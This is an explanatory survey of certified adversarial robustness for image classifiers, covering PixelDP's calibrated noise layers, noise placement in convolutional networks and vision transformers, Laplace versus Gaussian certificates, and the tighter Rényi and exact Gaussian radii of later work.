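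### Training without outgrowing the noise

The proof depends only on the noise at prediction time, so in principle one could train the network without noise. Lecuyer and colleagues found that almost no images were both correctly classified and certified when they did this. They therefore train as Liu and colleagues did, with one noise draw per step and the ordinary loss. This trains the network to give the correct class a high score on the inputs that the noise is likely to produce, which raises that class's expected score and lowers the others'.

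Adding noise after the first layer creates a new problem because training can weaken the noise's effect by rescaling the weights. Suppose training multiplies the first layer's weights by 100 and divides the next layer's weights by 100. The network computes the same function as before, but the noise is now 100 times weaker relative to the values it disturbs. Since noise makes training harder, gradient descent tends to rescale the weights this way, much as it reduced the learned noise levels in parametric noise injection. The rescaling also multiplies the sensitivity by 100, so a certificate would be false if it used the old sensitivity and would have a hundredth of the radius if it used the new one.

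PixelDP prevents this by keeping the strength of the noise fixed and resetting the sensitivity to at most 1 after every training step. For 1-norm attacks, it divides the columns of the weight matrix by their norms. For 2-norm attacks, it uses a projection that limits the singular values. The layers after the noise don't need these adjustments. On CIFAR-10, the adjustments raised the time per training step from 0.65 to at most 0.66 seconds, whereas adversarial training has to run an attack at every step.

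Yan and colleagues also check the sensitivity when they load a trained network, and their software does not certify a network that fails the check. In one experiment, they placed the noise after the first attention block of a vision transformer, where they had no usable bound on the sensitivity and so could not certify the network. Accuracy on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) stayed at the noise-free level however much noise they added, because the network had learned to absorb it.

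### PixelDP's results in 2018

Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five datasets. For the four smaller datasets, they added Gaussian noise after the first convolution. For ImageNet, they trained a small auto-encoder, a network that reproduces its input, with noise after its first layer. They placed it before an existing Inception-v3 classifier and briefly retrained the classifier to work with it. The table shows accuracy on clean images, in percent, for networks calibrated to different 2-norm attack sizes with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05.

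| Attack size | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.5 | 95.5 | 78.6 | 96.3 | 99.2 |
| 0.03 | – | 93.3 | 73.4 | 96.1 | 99.1 |
| 0.1 | 68.3 | 87.0 | 62.4 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| 0.3 | 57.7 | 70.9 | 44.3 | 79.6 | 98.2 |
| 1.0 | 37.7 | 44.3 | 22.1 | 28.2 | 11 |

The paper's running text gives 37.7% for CIFAR-10 at the highest noise level, apparently repeating the ImageNet figure. The noise at that level has a standard deviation of about 2.5, while pixels range from 0 to 1. The MNIST network then does little better than guessing among ten digits.

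On ImageNet, the network calibrated to 0.1 had a certified accuracy of 59% at a radius of 0.09, and the one calibrated to 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 40% at a radius of 0.2. These were the first certificates for networks and images of this size, but the radii are small. Within a 2-norm of 0.09, an attacker can change one pixel value by 23 brightness steps, or about 530 of the image's 268,203 values by one step each.

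On CIFAR-10, the network calibrated to 0.03 had the highest certified accuracy up to a radius of 0.03, the one calibrated to 0.1 had the highest from there to 0.14, and the one calibrated to 0.3 had the highest beyond that. The change at 0.14 is consistent with the ceiling of about 0.145 in the worked example.

Lecuyer and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise for 1-norm attacks on CIFAR-10. At a calibration size of 0.1, Laplace noise gave higher accuracy on clean images (90.5% versus 88.9%) and a larger maximum certified radius (0.22 versus 0.19). At 0.3, Gaussian noise gave certified accuracy about 1.5 percentage points higher than Laplace noise.

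They also attacked the networks, using a version of the Carlini-Wagner attack that averaged gradients over 20 noise draws per step. On ImageNet, an attack with a 2-norm of 0.5 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 11%, while the PixelDP network calibrated to 0.1 stayed above 60%. At 1.5, accuracy was zero for the undefended network, 30% for the PixelDP network calibrated to 0.1 and above 39% for the one calibrated to 0.3. On CIFAR-10, PixelDP did about as well as the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues against attacks of size up to about 1.2.

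These attacks are five to more than ten times as large as the certified radii, so no proof supports the accuracy figures. Using twenty draws per step was careful for 2018, but later attacks on other randomised defences did much better with more draws or better gradients. Lecuyer and colleagues also checked for signs of unreliable gradients and found none, but parametric noise injection later passed the same kind of check and then failed against an attack that averaged gradients. The comparison with adversarial training also favours PixelDP, because Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against maximum-norm attacks.

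A certificate can also filter predictions. On CIFAR-10, more than 60% of predictions had a certified radius of at least 0.05, and 93.9% of those were correct. Under attacks with a 2-norm up to 1.1, these predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of the adversarially trained network. But that network had to classify every image, including the hard ones that the filter removes. The filter therefore suits applications in which a person can handle the uncertain cases.

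PixelDP was weak against maximum-norm attacks. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness steps, its accuracy was 69%, 8 percentage points below adversarial training. At 0.06 its accuracy was zero, while the adversarially trained network had 22%. On SVHN its accuracy was slightly higher than that of an earlier certified defence at a budget of 0.015 (58.8% versus 57.1%), but lower at 0.03 (22.8% versus 32.7%).

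The certificates are even weaker against maximum-norm changes. Calibrating the noise to these changes would require the sensitivity to them, which is hard to compute, so PixelDP uses loose bounds. One can also convert a 2-norm certificate, but a change of size r in the maximum norm can have a 2-norm of r·√n in an image with n values. On MNIST, where images have 784 values, matching a maximum-norm radius of 0.1 would take a 2-norm radius of 2.8. Earlier certified defences had certified accuracies of 65% and 91.6% on MNIST at a maximum-norm radius of 0.1. PixelDP reached the same accuracies at 2-norm radii of 0.39 and 0.19. For an ImageNet photograph, a 2-norm radius of 0.09 guarantees a maximum-norm radius of less than a twentieth of one brightness step.

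### The same method with newer training

Yan and colleagues repeated PixelDP's 2018 ImageNet experiment in 2026 with the same type of auto-encoder and Gaussian noise. With Inception-v3, accuracy was 73.7%, 68.4% and 50.9% at calibration sizes of 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, which is 5 to 13 percentage points above the original results. The undefended network's accuracy was almost the same as in 2018 (77.8% against 77.5%), and each prediction used only one noise draw, so neither a better classifier nor more averaging explains the gain. Much of the accuracy that PixelDP lost in 2018 was evidently not an inevitable result of the noise.

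Certified accuracy also depends on training, because the proof holds for any weights after the noise layer. On CIFAR-10, Yan and colleagues trained two vision transformers with the same noise and settings, adding adversarial training for one. This raised certified accuracy from 45.0% to 53.3% at a radius of 0.05 and from 32.7% to 43.4% at 0.10. Training for longer without adversarial examples did slightly better, reaching 57.7% and 45.3%. On SVHN, one adversarially trained network gave every image the same label. Such a network has a certificate at every radius and is "certifiably correct" on the 19.6% of images with that label, so certified accuracy means little unless ordinary accuracy is reported too.

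Laplace noise was harder to use in transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Yan and colleagues added the noise right after this step. With the smallest Laplace noise they tried, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.9% to 28.9%. The strength of the noise doesn't explain the drop, because accuracy was still 84.8% with Gaussian noise that had a larger standard deviation.

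The cause was PixelDP's formula for the 1-norm sensitivity of a convolution. It adds up all the weights that belong to one colour channel, as if they all applied to a single pixel. When the patches don't overlap, only a small share of the weights apply to each pixel, so the formula gives a valid but far too high value. Forcing this value down to 1 shrank the image's signal to about 4% of the noise. Accuracy rose to 70.8% with the exact 1-norm sensitivity, and to 85.5% with a limit on the 2-norm sensitivity instead.

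The 2-norm limit left the network without a certificate, because the proof for Laplace noise uses the 1-norm. Yan and colleagues filled the gap with a result from the privacy literature. If the shift has a 2-norm of at most D, Laplace noise of scale b gives (ε, δ) differential privacy with

ε = D²/(2b²) + (D/b) · √(2 ln(1/δ))

however many values the layer has. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, this requires a standard deviation of 3.73·D, compared with 2.54·D for PixelDP's Gaussian formula, so Gaussian noise remains the better choice against 2-norm attacks.

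## Where in the network should the noise go?

PixelDP's proof works for noise at any depth, as long as the sensitivity of everything before the noise can be bounded. Lecuyer and colleagues describe four placements: on the pixels, after the first layer, deeper in the network, or inside a separate auto-encoder in front of the classifier. The placements differ in how easy the bound is to compute and in how much information about the image remains after the noise is added.

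### On the pixels or after the first layer

When the noise is added to the pixels, no layers come before it, so the sensitivity is 1 in both the 1-norm and the 2-norm. There are also no earlier weights that training could increase to make the noise relatively small.

If the noise is added after a linear first layer, the sensitivity is the norm of that layer's weight matrix. Any preprocessing before the layer also affects the sensitivity. Lecuyer and colleagues had to remove a standard step that divides each image by its own contrast, because the step's sensitivity depends on the image. When an image is nearly uniform, its contrast is close to zero, so the division greatly magnifies small changes. Removing the step slightly raised the accuracy of the undefended networks.

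Against an attacker whose changes are limited in 2-norm, Gaussian noise after the first layer has no advantage in principle over noise on the pixels. Suppose the first layer multiplies the image by a matrix W with a largest singular value of 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. A network with the same noise on the pixels can reproduce this exactly. It multiplies the noisy image by W, which shrinks the noise in some directions, and then adds noise in those directions until the standard deviation is σ again. The expected scores are the same in both networks, and so is the certificate. A network with noise after the first layer can't always reproduce one with noise on the pixels, because W may shrink parts of the image, and the noise can then hide them.

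Against a 1-norm attacker, adding the noise after the first layer can work better than adding it to the pixels. If a layer sums four pixels, changing one pixel by 1 changes the sum by 1, so the sensitivity is 1 and the sum needs only one Laplace draw of scale b. Adding such a draw to each pixel instead would put four draws in the sum and double the standard deviation of its noise. Noise after the layer therefore preserves broad patterns better, but only a few of them, because keeping the sensitivity at 1 limits the absolute weights from each pixel to all the outputs to a total of 1. Against a 2-norm attacker, the sum has a sensitivity of 2, so its noise must be doubled, which cancels the gain.

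### Deeper in the network

Lecuyer and colleagues bound the sensitivity of two consecutive functions by multiplying their individual sensitivities. Two layers of norm 3 give a bound of 9, so certifying the same pixel radius with noise after them takes nine times as much noise as at the input. For a 2-norm attack of size 0.1 with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the Gaussian standard deviation rises from 0.254 to 2.29, and a third such layer would raise it to 6.9.

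Making the noise nine times stronger would do no harm if the differences between cats and dogs also grew ninefold. They usually grow less, because the bound describes the worst direction. The bound may even overstate the growth in that direction. Suppose the first layer multiplies one value by 3 and another by 1/3, and the second layer does the reverse. Each layer has norm 3, but together they leave both values unchanged, so the true sensitivity is 1 and the noise is nine times stronger than necessary. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with bounded sensitivity, that multiplying the layers' constants usually gives a far too pessimistic estimate.

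Some layers do not increase the sensitivity bound. ReLU, the common activation function that sets negative values to zero, is one of them because its sensitivity is 1. Lecuyer and colleagues did not think batch normalisation, which rescales values using statistics from the training data, suited this kind of bound.

*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests training the layers before the noise to be less sensitive, which permits less noise. But dividing a layer's weights by 3 shrinks the image's signal as much as the attack, so training has to find weights that shrink the attack more than the signal.

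Brau and colleagues describe several ways to keep the norm of every layer at 1 or below. Some add a penalty during training, some compute the weights with a formula that can only produce matrices within this limit, and some restrict each training step. A network built entirely this way doesn't need noise. If its scores have a 2-norm sensitivity of Δ and the top class leads by m, no change smaller than m/(√2·Δ) can alter the label. One run of the network gives this radius, with no sampling error. Placing the noise deeper means controlling the norms of more layers, and controlling them all would make the noise unnecessary. Lecuyer and colleagues recommend placing it early and treating the remaining layers as post-processing.

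### In a separate auto-encoder

PixelDP's ImageNet experiment puts an auto-encoder in front of the classifier, which makes the defence a separate component. The noise comes after the auto-encoder's first convolution, so the sensitivity calculation again involves just one linear layer.

Putting the noise in an auto-encoder is practical because the auto-encoder is much smaller than an ImageNet classifier, trains faster, and can be used with a classifier someone else has trained. Adapting Inception-v3 to the finished auto-encoder took only 20,000 training steps. However, the certificate is no stronger than it would be with the same noise layer at the front of the classifier.

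### Connections around the noise

Many networks contain skip connections, which copy values past one or more layers. The proof fails if one of them carries clean values around the noise layer. For example, if h receives both the noisy values and the original image, it may well learn to rely on the image, which is more informative. Every draw then gives the same scores as an undefended network, say 0.99 for cat and 0.01 for dog. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, PixelDP's condition requires the cat score to exceed about 0.26, so the image gets a certificate even though an adversarial example may exist well within the certified radius.

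Skip connections that don't bypass the noise layer are safe. Those after it copy only noisy values, so a residual network can keep all its skip connections if the noise comes before the first of them. For those before it, the sensitivity calculation must include both routes. A block that outputs x + f(x) has a sensitivity of at most 1 plus that of f.

A second route is also safe if it has noise of its own. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves this for defences that look at the image several times, even when each look depends on the results of earlier ones. Looks with Gaussian noise σ₁, σ₂ and so on protect as well as a single look with noise σ, where

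1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two independent noisy copies of the input, each with noise of standard deviation 0.354, give the network as much information about the input as one copy with 0.25. As the noise on any one route through the network approaches zero, so does the combined noise level σ, and the guarantee disappears.

### Noise in every layer

Lecuyer and colleagues object to the noise in every layer of Random Self-Ensemble, since calibrated noise in one place is enough. But Random Self-Ensemble's first noise layer acts on the pixels, where the sensitivity is 1, and all its later noise is part of h, the computation that follows that layer, so the two designs are closer than the objection suggests. The pixel noise of 0.2 gives ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 for 2-norm attacks up to about 0.079. Random Self-Ensemble's more confident predictions can therefore be certified, although Liu and colleagues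 never computed the certificates.

The later noise adds nothing to this proof and makes classification harder. Noise in hidden layers alone, such as Nguyen and colleagues used against query-only attacks, provides no certificate without a bound on the sensitivity of the layers before it.

### Why attention is a problem

In September 2026 Yan and colleagues examined where the noise can go in a vision transformer. Their small network cuts a 32-by-32 image into 64 patches. A linear layer called the patch embedding turns the 48 values of each patch into a token of 192 numbers. Self-attention then replaces each token with a weighted average of transformed versions of all the tokens. The weights depend on the dot products between tokens, so a change in the image alters both the weights and the transformed tokens being averaged.

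*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) proves that standard self-attention has no sensitivity bound that holds for all inputs, in any p-norm. In a toy example with three tokens of one number each, s, t and −t, attention replaces the first token with an average of all three, weighting each in proportion to exp(s · token). At s = 0 the weights are equal and the average is 0. If s rises slightly, weight moves from −t to t, and the average rises (1 + 2t²)/3 times as fast as s. This rate grows without limit as t increases, from 1 at t = 1 to 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100.

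Pixels have a limited range, so real tokens are limited in size and some finite bound exists. But according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known bounds grow with the number of tokens and their size. They also cover only the attention step, while a certificate needs a bound on the whole path from the pixels. That path includes layer normalisation, which can magnify a change without limit when the values in a token are nearly equal.

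Researchers have tried replacing the dot product in attention with a distance or a cosine similarity, because the sensitivity of these versions can be bounded. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified this way at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Yan and colleagues instead add the noise right after the patch embedding. Attention is then post-processing, so its sensitivity doesn't affect the certificate. They hold the 2-norm sensitivity of the patch embedding at 1, so a radius certified at the noise layer also holds for the input pixels.

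With Gaussian noise after the patch embedding, accuracy on SVHN was 95.2%, 83.5% and 19.6% at the three lowest noise levels. Always guessing the most common digit would also score 19.6%. When the noise came after the first attention block instead, the network learned to counteract it, so accuracy stayed near 97% and no prediction could receive a certificate.

### The failure of Laplace noise

Laplace noise failed in this study because of the 1-norm limit, inherited from PixelDP, on the patch embedding's weights. Limiting the largest singular value instead (a spectral constraint) restored the accuracy. The table shows accuracy in percent from single noise draws at the lowest noise level, a calibration size of 0.03.

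| Dataset | No noise | Gaussian, spectral | Laplace, inherited 1-norm | Laplace, spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 84.8 | 28.9 | 85.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.8 | 56.2 | 7.5 | 59.9 |
| SVHN | 97.0 | 95.2 | 19.6 | 96.4 |

In the patch embedding, the total that the inherited rule limits to 1 covers C = 3,072 weights per colour channel (192 outputs times 16 pixel positions). For random weights, the total grows in proportion to C, while the largest singular value grows only like √M + √N, where M = 192 is the number of outputs and N = 48 the number of inputs per patch. The ratio between them is about

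0.80 · C / (√M + √N)

which comes to 118. Yan and colleagues measured 123. Under the inherited rule, the image's signal is therefore about 123 times weaker than under the spectral constraint, while the noise stays the same.

The formula also explains why the problem had gone unnoticed. The first layer of their ResNet-50 has only 576 weights per channel and a measured ratio of 38. With the inherited rule and the same Laplace noise, that network still reached 85.3% on CIFAR-10. PixelDP's ImageNet auto-encoder has 3,200 weights per channel, and Laplace noise again reduced accuracy. At a calibration size of 0.1, Inception-v3 scored 36.7% with Laplace noise and 73.7% with Gaussian noise.

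The ratio of 123 is for an untrained layer. In a run that Yan and colleagues tracked, the ratio started at 137, fell to 54 within 20 passes through the training data, and then stayed near 55. Training therefore recovers part of the signal, but much too little.

Part of the loss arises because the inherited rule overestimates the 1-norm sensitivity. It totals all the weights, but each pixel is multiplied by only a sixteenth of them. The total is exact for an ordinary convolution that moves one pixel at a time, because every pixel is then multiplied by every weight. For the network that scored 70.8% with the exact sensitivity held at 1, the rule would have given 14.1. PixelDP's original Laplace proof covers that network against 1-norm attacks, so the simplest repair for such attacks is to calculate the norm correctly.

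### A certificate for the repaired network

The privacy guarantee for Laplace noise under a 2-norm limit, which covers the network that scored 85.5%, comes from *Count on Your Elders* (2024). Yan and colleagues adapted it to PixelDP and derived it directly.

Let v be the shift that an attack causes at the noise layer and D the largest 2-norm it can have. The quantity to control is the logarithm of how much likelier a noisy result is for the original image than for the altered one:

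(1/b) · Σ (|zᵢ − vᵢ| − |zᵢ|)

where zᵢ are the noise values. Each term of the sum is at most |vᵢ|. The original proof assumes that every term reaches this maximum at once, which gives ‖v‖₁/b. With 12,288 independent noise values, that is extremely unlikely. The new proof looks at the typical value instead:

1. The average of each term, after division by b, is at most vᵢ²/(2b²), so the average of the whole sum is at most D²/(2b²).
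2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sum of independent, bounded random numbers can stray from its average. Here the sum exceeds its average by more than (D/b) · √(2 ln(1/δ)) with a probability of at most δ.
3. Adding the two amounts gives ε, and δ covers the rare draws that exceed it.

For example, suppose an attack has a 2-norm of 0.1, spread evenly over all 12,288 values, and b = 0.264. The original argument only bounds the logarithm by 42, which is useless. The new one gives ε = 1 with δ = 0.05.

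At this ε and δ, the formula for Laplace noise gives a standard deviation 1.47 times the one PixelDP's formula gives for Gaussian noise. Both formulas may give more noise than necessary, so the true ratio may be different. The new bound let Yan and colleagues certify the repaired networks without retraining them. These are the certified accuracies, in percent, of the networks trained at a calibration size of 0.1.

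| Dataset | Radius 0 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.2 | 69.1 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.0 | 48.2 | 46.6 |
| SVHN | 95.0 | 92.5 | 91.6 |

The calibration size of 0.1 is only a label for the noise level. These networks still use the weaker noise from the original Laplace formula, with a standard deviation of 0.141. At that noise level, the new bound gives ε = 2.95 for an attack size of 0.1. Some correct predictions fail the condition even at radius 0, because it still requires a lead of 2δ plus a margin for sampling error.

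A second CIFAR-10 Laplace network of the same kind had a certified accuracy of 51.7% at a radius of 0.05. The best Gaussian network in the study, which used stronger noise, had 57.7%. Yan and colleagues also trained the same transformer with Gaussian noise of 0.254 on the pixels. Its ordinary accuracy was 81.6%, close to the second Laplace network's 81.1%, but its certified accuracy at 0.05 was much higher, at 75.8%. Much of that gap comes from a tighter certificate that they used only for the pixel noise.

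Placement also seems to matter. Gaussian noise of the same strength, added after the patch embedding, gave an accuracy of 70.2%. Part of the difference from 81.6% may come from the scoring, since the 70.2% is based on single draws and the 81.6% on averages. But the direction of the difference is consistent with the argument that first-layer noise cannot preserve more of the image than pixel noise.

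Yan and colleagues trained each network once, from a single random seed, so they draw conclusions only from the large effects. The jump from 28.9% to 85.5% is convincing, especially since it recurs on other datasets. The 0.7-point lead over Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 is too small to support a conclusion.

### Radii in an internal space

A certificate at an internal layer covers changes to that layer's values, up to some radius. Dividing this radius by the sensitivity of everything before the layer gives a pixel radius. If that sensitivity were 50, an internal radius of 0.1 would become a pixel radius of 0.002, or half a brightness step in one pixel value. Without a bound on the sensitivity, the internal radius can't be converted to a pixel radius.

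Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, computed radii of this kind. They compared ordinary classifiers with concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-readable attributes, such as a bird's features, and then use them to predict the class. The images came from a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers (the latent code) into a picture. Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the latent code many times, generated a picture from each noisy code and took a vote among the classifier's predictions. The certificate covers every change to the latent code with a 2-norm up to the radius.

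On a dataset of 200 bird species with noise of 0.10, the average certified radius was 0.103 for the ordinary classifier and 0.092 for the concept model. On the easier RIVAL-10 dataset with noise of 0.30, both averaged about 0.74. These figures allow a comparison between two classifiers that use the same generator, but not on RIVAL-10, where both models' radii were close to the most that 1,000 draws can certify at each noise level.

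None of these radii protects an uploaded photograph. A photograph doesn't come with a latent code, and after an attacker changes a few pixels, the generator may be unable to produce the result from any code. A pixel certificate needs a network that computes a code from the photograph, with a bound on how far the code moves when the pixels change. Bounding the generator's sensitivity wouldn't provide this, because it would only limit how far the pixels move when the code changes. Zhang and colleagues state that their results don't replace evaluations in pixel space.

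The same study also certified against a different kind of change by randomly flipping the generator's concepts, such as the presence or absence of an attribute. The radius is then measured in flips. When each concept had a 20% chance of flipping, the average radius was about three of the 18 concepts on RIVAL-10 and close to zero on the bird dataset.

*Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) instead adds the noise to the input and certifies the features, the internal values that an encoder computes from the image. For any change to the input within the certified radius, the averaged features keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with those of the clean image, so they turn by at most 60 degrees. This radius is in input units, so it applies to an attacker who changes pixels. But a turn of 60 degrees may still change the label, so certifying a prediction also requires a bound on the classifier that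 uses the features.

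## How much larger a radius can the same noise certify?

A better proof can certify a larger radius with the same noise and scores. Suppose an image's top two classes have expected scores of exactly 0.9 and 0.1 under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on the pixels. PixelDP's condition, with the best choice of ε and δ, certifies a 2-norm radius of about 0.39σ. Within a year of PixelDP, one group had raised this to 1.03σ and another to 1.28σ, the largest radius that any proof using only the two scores can certify.

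### Rényi divergence

Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, made the first improvement. They replaced ε and δ with the Rényi divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions P and Q differ:

D_α(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) · log E_Q[(P/Q)^α]

The order α can be any number above 1. A higher order gives more weight to outcomes that are much likelier under P than under Q. The proof has three steps:

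1. If an attack has a 2-norm of r, the divergence between the noisy copies of the altered image and those of the original is αr²/(2σ²).
2. Nothing the network computes from the noisy copies can increase this divergence, so it also limits how far the class probabilities can move.
3. To change the winner, the attacker must at least make the top two classes equal. This takes a divergence of at least −log(1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2M).

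Here p₁ and p₂ are the two highest probabilities, and M = (½(p₁^(1−α) + p₂^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)) is a kind of average of them. The certified radius is the r at which the divergence in step 1 reaches the threshold in step 3, using the α that makes r largest. When p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, the best α is about 1.5.

The same argument works for Laplace noise and 1-norm attacks. Letting α grow without limit gives a radius of −b · ln(1 − p₁ + p₂), where b is the scale of the noise. In the earlier PixelDP example, with scores of 0.90 for cat and 0.06 for dog and b = 0.1, this raises the certified radius from 0.135 to 0.183.

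### The exact bound for Gaussian noise

Cohen and colleagues instead worked out the worst case. They considered every classifier that labels a share pA of the noisy copies of an image x as class A, and found the one whose share falls the most when an attacker moves the image by a distance r in some direction.

Every possible noisy image has one probability density before the attack and another after it. The worst classifier assigns A to images that together have probability pA before the attack and as little as possible afterwards. It chooses the images with the lowest ratio of density after the attack to density before it, adding them in order of increasing ratio until their total probability before the attack reaches pA. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a standard result on statistical tests, proves that no other choice with the same probability before the attack gives A a lower probability afterwards.

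For Gaussian noise the ratio is

exp((r·s − r²/2)/σ²)

where s is the distance from x to z, measured along the direction of the attack. The ratio depends only on s and increases with it. The worst classifier therefore assigns A to everything up to a certain value of s and nothing beyond. This region is a half-space, with a flat boundary at right angles to the attack. The other directions have no effect, which is why the number of pixels doesn't appear in the result.

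What remains is a problem about a single normal variable. Let Φ⁻¹(p) be the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so that Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28. The boundary of the half-space lies at s = σ · Φ⁻¹(pA). The attack moves the centre of the noise towards it by r, and class A's share falls to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ)

A rival class B with a share of pB gains the most if its region is a half-space at the far end, in which case its share rises to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). Class A stays ahead as long as r is below

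R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

If class A gets 90% of the votes and its rival gets 10%, an attack of size σ leaves A with at least 61% and the rival with at most 39%. An attack of size 1.28σ could bring both to 50%.

The table compares the three certificates, with radii in multiples of σ.

| Top two scores | PixelDP | Rényi divergence | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
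| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.39 | 1.03 | 1.28 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.55 | 1.91 | 2.33 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.57 | no limit | no limit |

Most of PixelDP's shortfall comes from its formula for Gaussian noise rather than from its use of differential privacy. If we replace that formula with Balle and Wang's exact condition, PixelDP's rule certifies a radius of about 1.05σ in the second row, slightly more than the Rényi bound.

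The exact bound is tight in the sense that, for any attack larger than R, some classifier with the same vote shares would change its answer. But the network in use may be much more robust than that classifier. Cohen and colleagues construct an extreme case, in which the classifier gives the wrong class only in a narrow band centred on the image. If the band contains 49% of the noisy copies, the certified radius is only 0.025σ. But moving the image in any direction either takes it away from the centre of the band or keeps it there, so the share of noisy copies in the band never rises above 49% and no attack of any size succeeds.

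A larger radius therefore requires more information about the network than its vote shares. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) uses a bound on the network's slope, which means the network's scores can change only gradually. This rules out the worst-case classifier, which switches abruptly from one class to another at its boundary. The resulting radius is larger, but noise layers were attractive partly because they made such a bound unnecessary.

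### The certificate as a limit on slope

In 2019 two other groups found a more general result that leads to the same radius. It applies to any function with values between 0 and 1, such as the score of one class. If p(x) is the function's average over Gaussian noise centred on x, then Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1/σ-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most r/σ when x moves by a distance r.

In the example, the transformed scores are 1.28 and −1.28. An attack of size r can lower the first and raise the second by at most r/σ each, so they cannot become equal until r reaches 1.28σ. This version covers averaged scores as well as votes, so it also applies to PixelDP's averaged classifier.

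The transformation matters because an averaged score can change quickly near 0.5 but only slowly near 0 or 1. Without it, the best limit on the slope of the averaged score is about 0.40/σ. This gives a radius of 1.00σ in the example, and no more than 1.25σ however confident the classifier is.

Here the noise alone limits the slope, whereas in the networks that Brau and colleagues describe, the weights of every layer limit it.

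### Internal layers and several steps

Cohen and colleagues prove their result for independent Gaussian noise of equal strength on every input value. Privacy accounting also covers noise added after an internal layer, if the sensitivity up to that point has a known bound. For several years, researchers who wanted the larger radius mostly gave up this flexibility.

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing*, co-written by Mathias Lécuyer of PixelDP, derives exactly the radius of Cohen and colleagues from a newer definition called f-differential privacy. A single pair of ε and δ gives only a rough description of how much a noisy output reveals. The newer definition describes how well the best possible statistical test could tell which of two images the output came from. For Gaussian noise, this is equivalent to using every valid pair of ε and δ at once.

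The same derivation works inside a network. If the part before the noise has a 2-norm sensitivity of Δ, the certified radius is

(σ/2Δ) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Yan and colleagues could therefore have used this formula for their transformers with Gaussian noise after the patch embedding, which would have removed part of the disadvantage relative to pixel noise. However, the formula is no longer tight for internal layers, because an attacker who can only change pixels may be unable to produce the worst shift at the noise layer.

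For defences that look at an image several times, σ in the formula is the combined noise level given earlier. Letting each look depend on the previous ones does not reduce the certified radius compared with planning the same number of looks in advance.

The ratio in the Neyman-Pearson argument becomes too hard to calculate for more complicated kinds of randomness. Rose and Oprea (2026) face this problem in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, which considers attackers who alter training data as well as test images. Their defence trains models on random subsets of the data and adds noise to the images and labels. The number of possible subsets is enormous, so they bound a divergence for each part of the process and combine the bounds. Among other divergences, they use the older Rényi divergence because it is easy to combine across independent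 sources of noise, even though it gives a smaller radius in the simplest case.

### Better classifiers behind the same proof

These proofs hold however the network was trained, so anything that makes it more accurate on noisy images increases the certified radius without a new proof.

The simplest method is to train on noisy images, as Lecuyer and colleagues did. Cohen and colleagues found that certified accuracy was highest when the training noise matched the noise used at prediction. When the two differed, too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much. Li and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises different outputs for an image and its noisy copy.

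Later methods train for the certificate more directly:

- SmoothAdv (2019) trains the network on adversarial examples computed against the averaged classifier.
- MACER (2020) makes the certified radius itself part of the training objective.
- Consistency regularisation (2020) rewards the network for giving similar answers to different noisy copies of the same image.

Another option is to pass the noisy image through a denoiser and then to an unmodified classifier. The proof treats the two as one network, and the classifier doesn't need to have been trained on noisy images. Purification defences such as DiffPure used the same idea earlier, but the evidence for them came from attacks. The certificate here also requires adding Gaussian noise of known strength to the input and taking a vote over many draws.

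The best-known version uses a diffusion model as the denoiser. Such a model learns to remove noise at many levels, so the defender picks the level that matches σ, rescales the noisy image to fit, and runs the model once. Running it in many small steps, as DiffPure does, would be slower and let errors build up.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out a weakness. The model works by estimating the noise and subtracting it, so the classifier receives

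clean image + σ · (true noise − estimated noise)

The second term grows with σ, so strong noise can produce images unlike any the classifier saw in training. One training method searches for the noise that causes the most damaging errors of this kind and trains the classifier on the results. This raised certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### Certified accuracy since 2019

In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) measured the diffusion-denoiser method with the classifier as supplied, using 10,000 noise draws per image and a failure probability of 0.001. The table compares their results with those of Cohen and colleagues (2019), who trained ResNets on noisy images and used 100,000 draws with the same failure probability. Both use the exact bound. The figures are certified accuracies in percent at different 2-norm radii.

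| Dataset and noise | Method | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | Noise training | 77 | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.25 | Denoiser | 86.6 | 57.0 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | Noise training | 66 | 43 | 22 | 8 |
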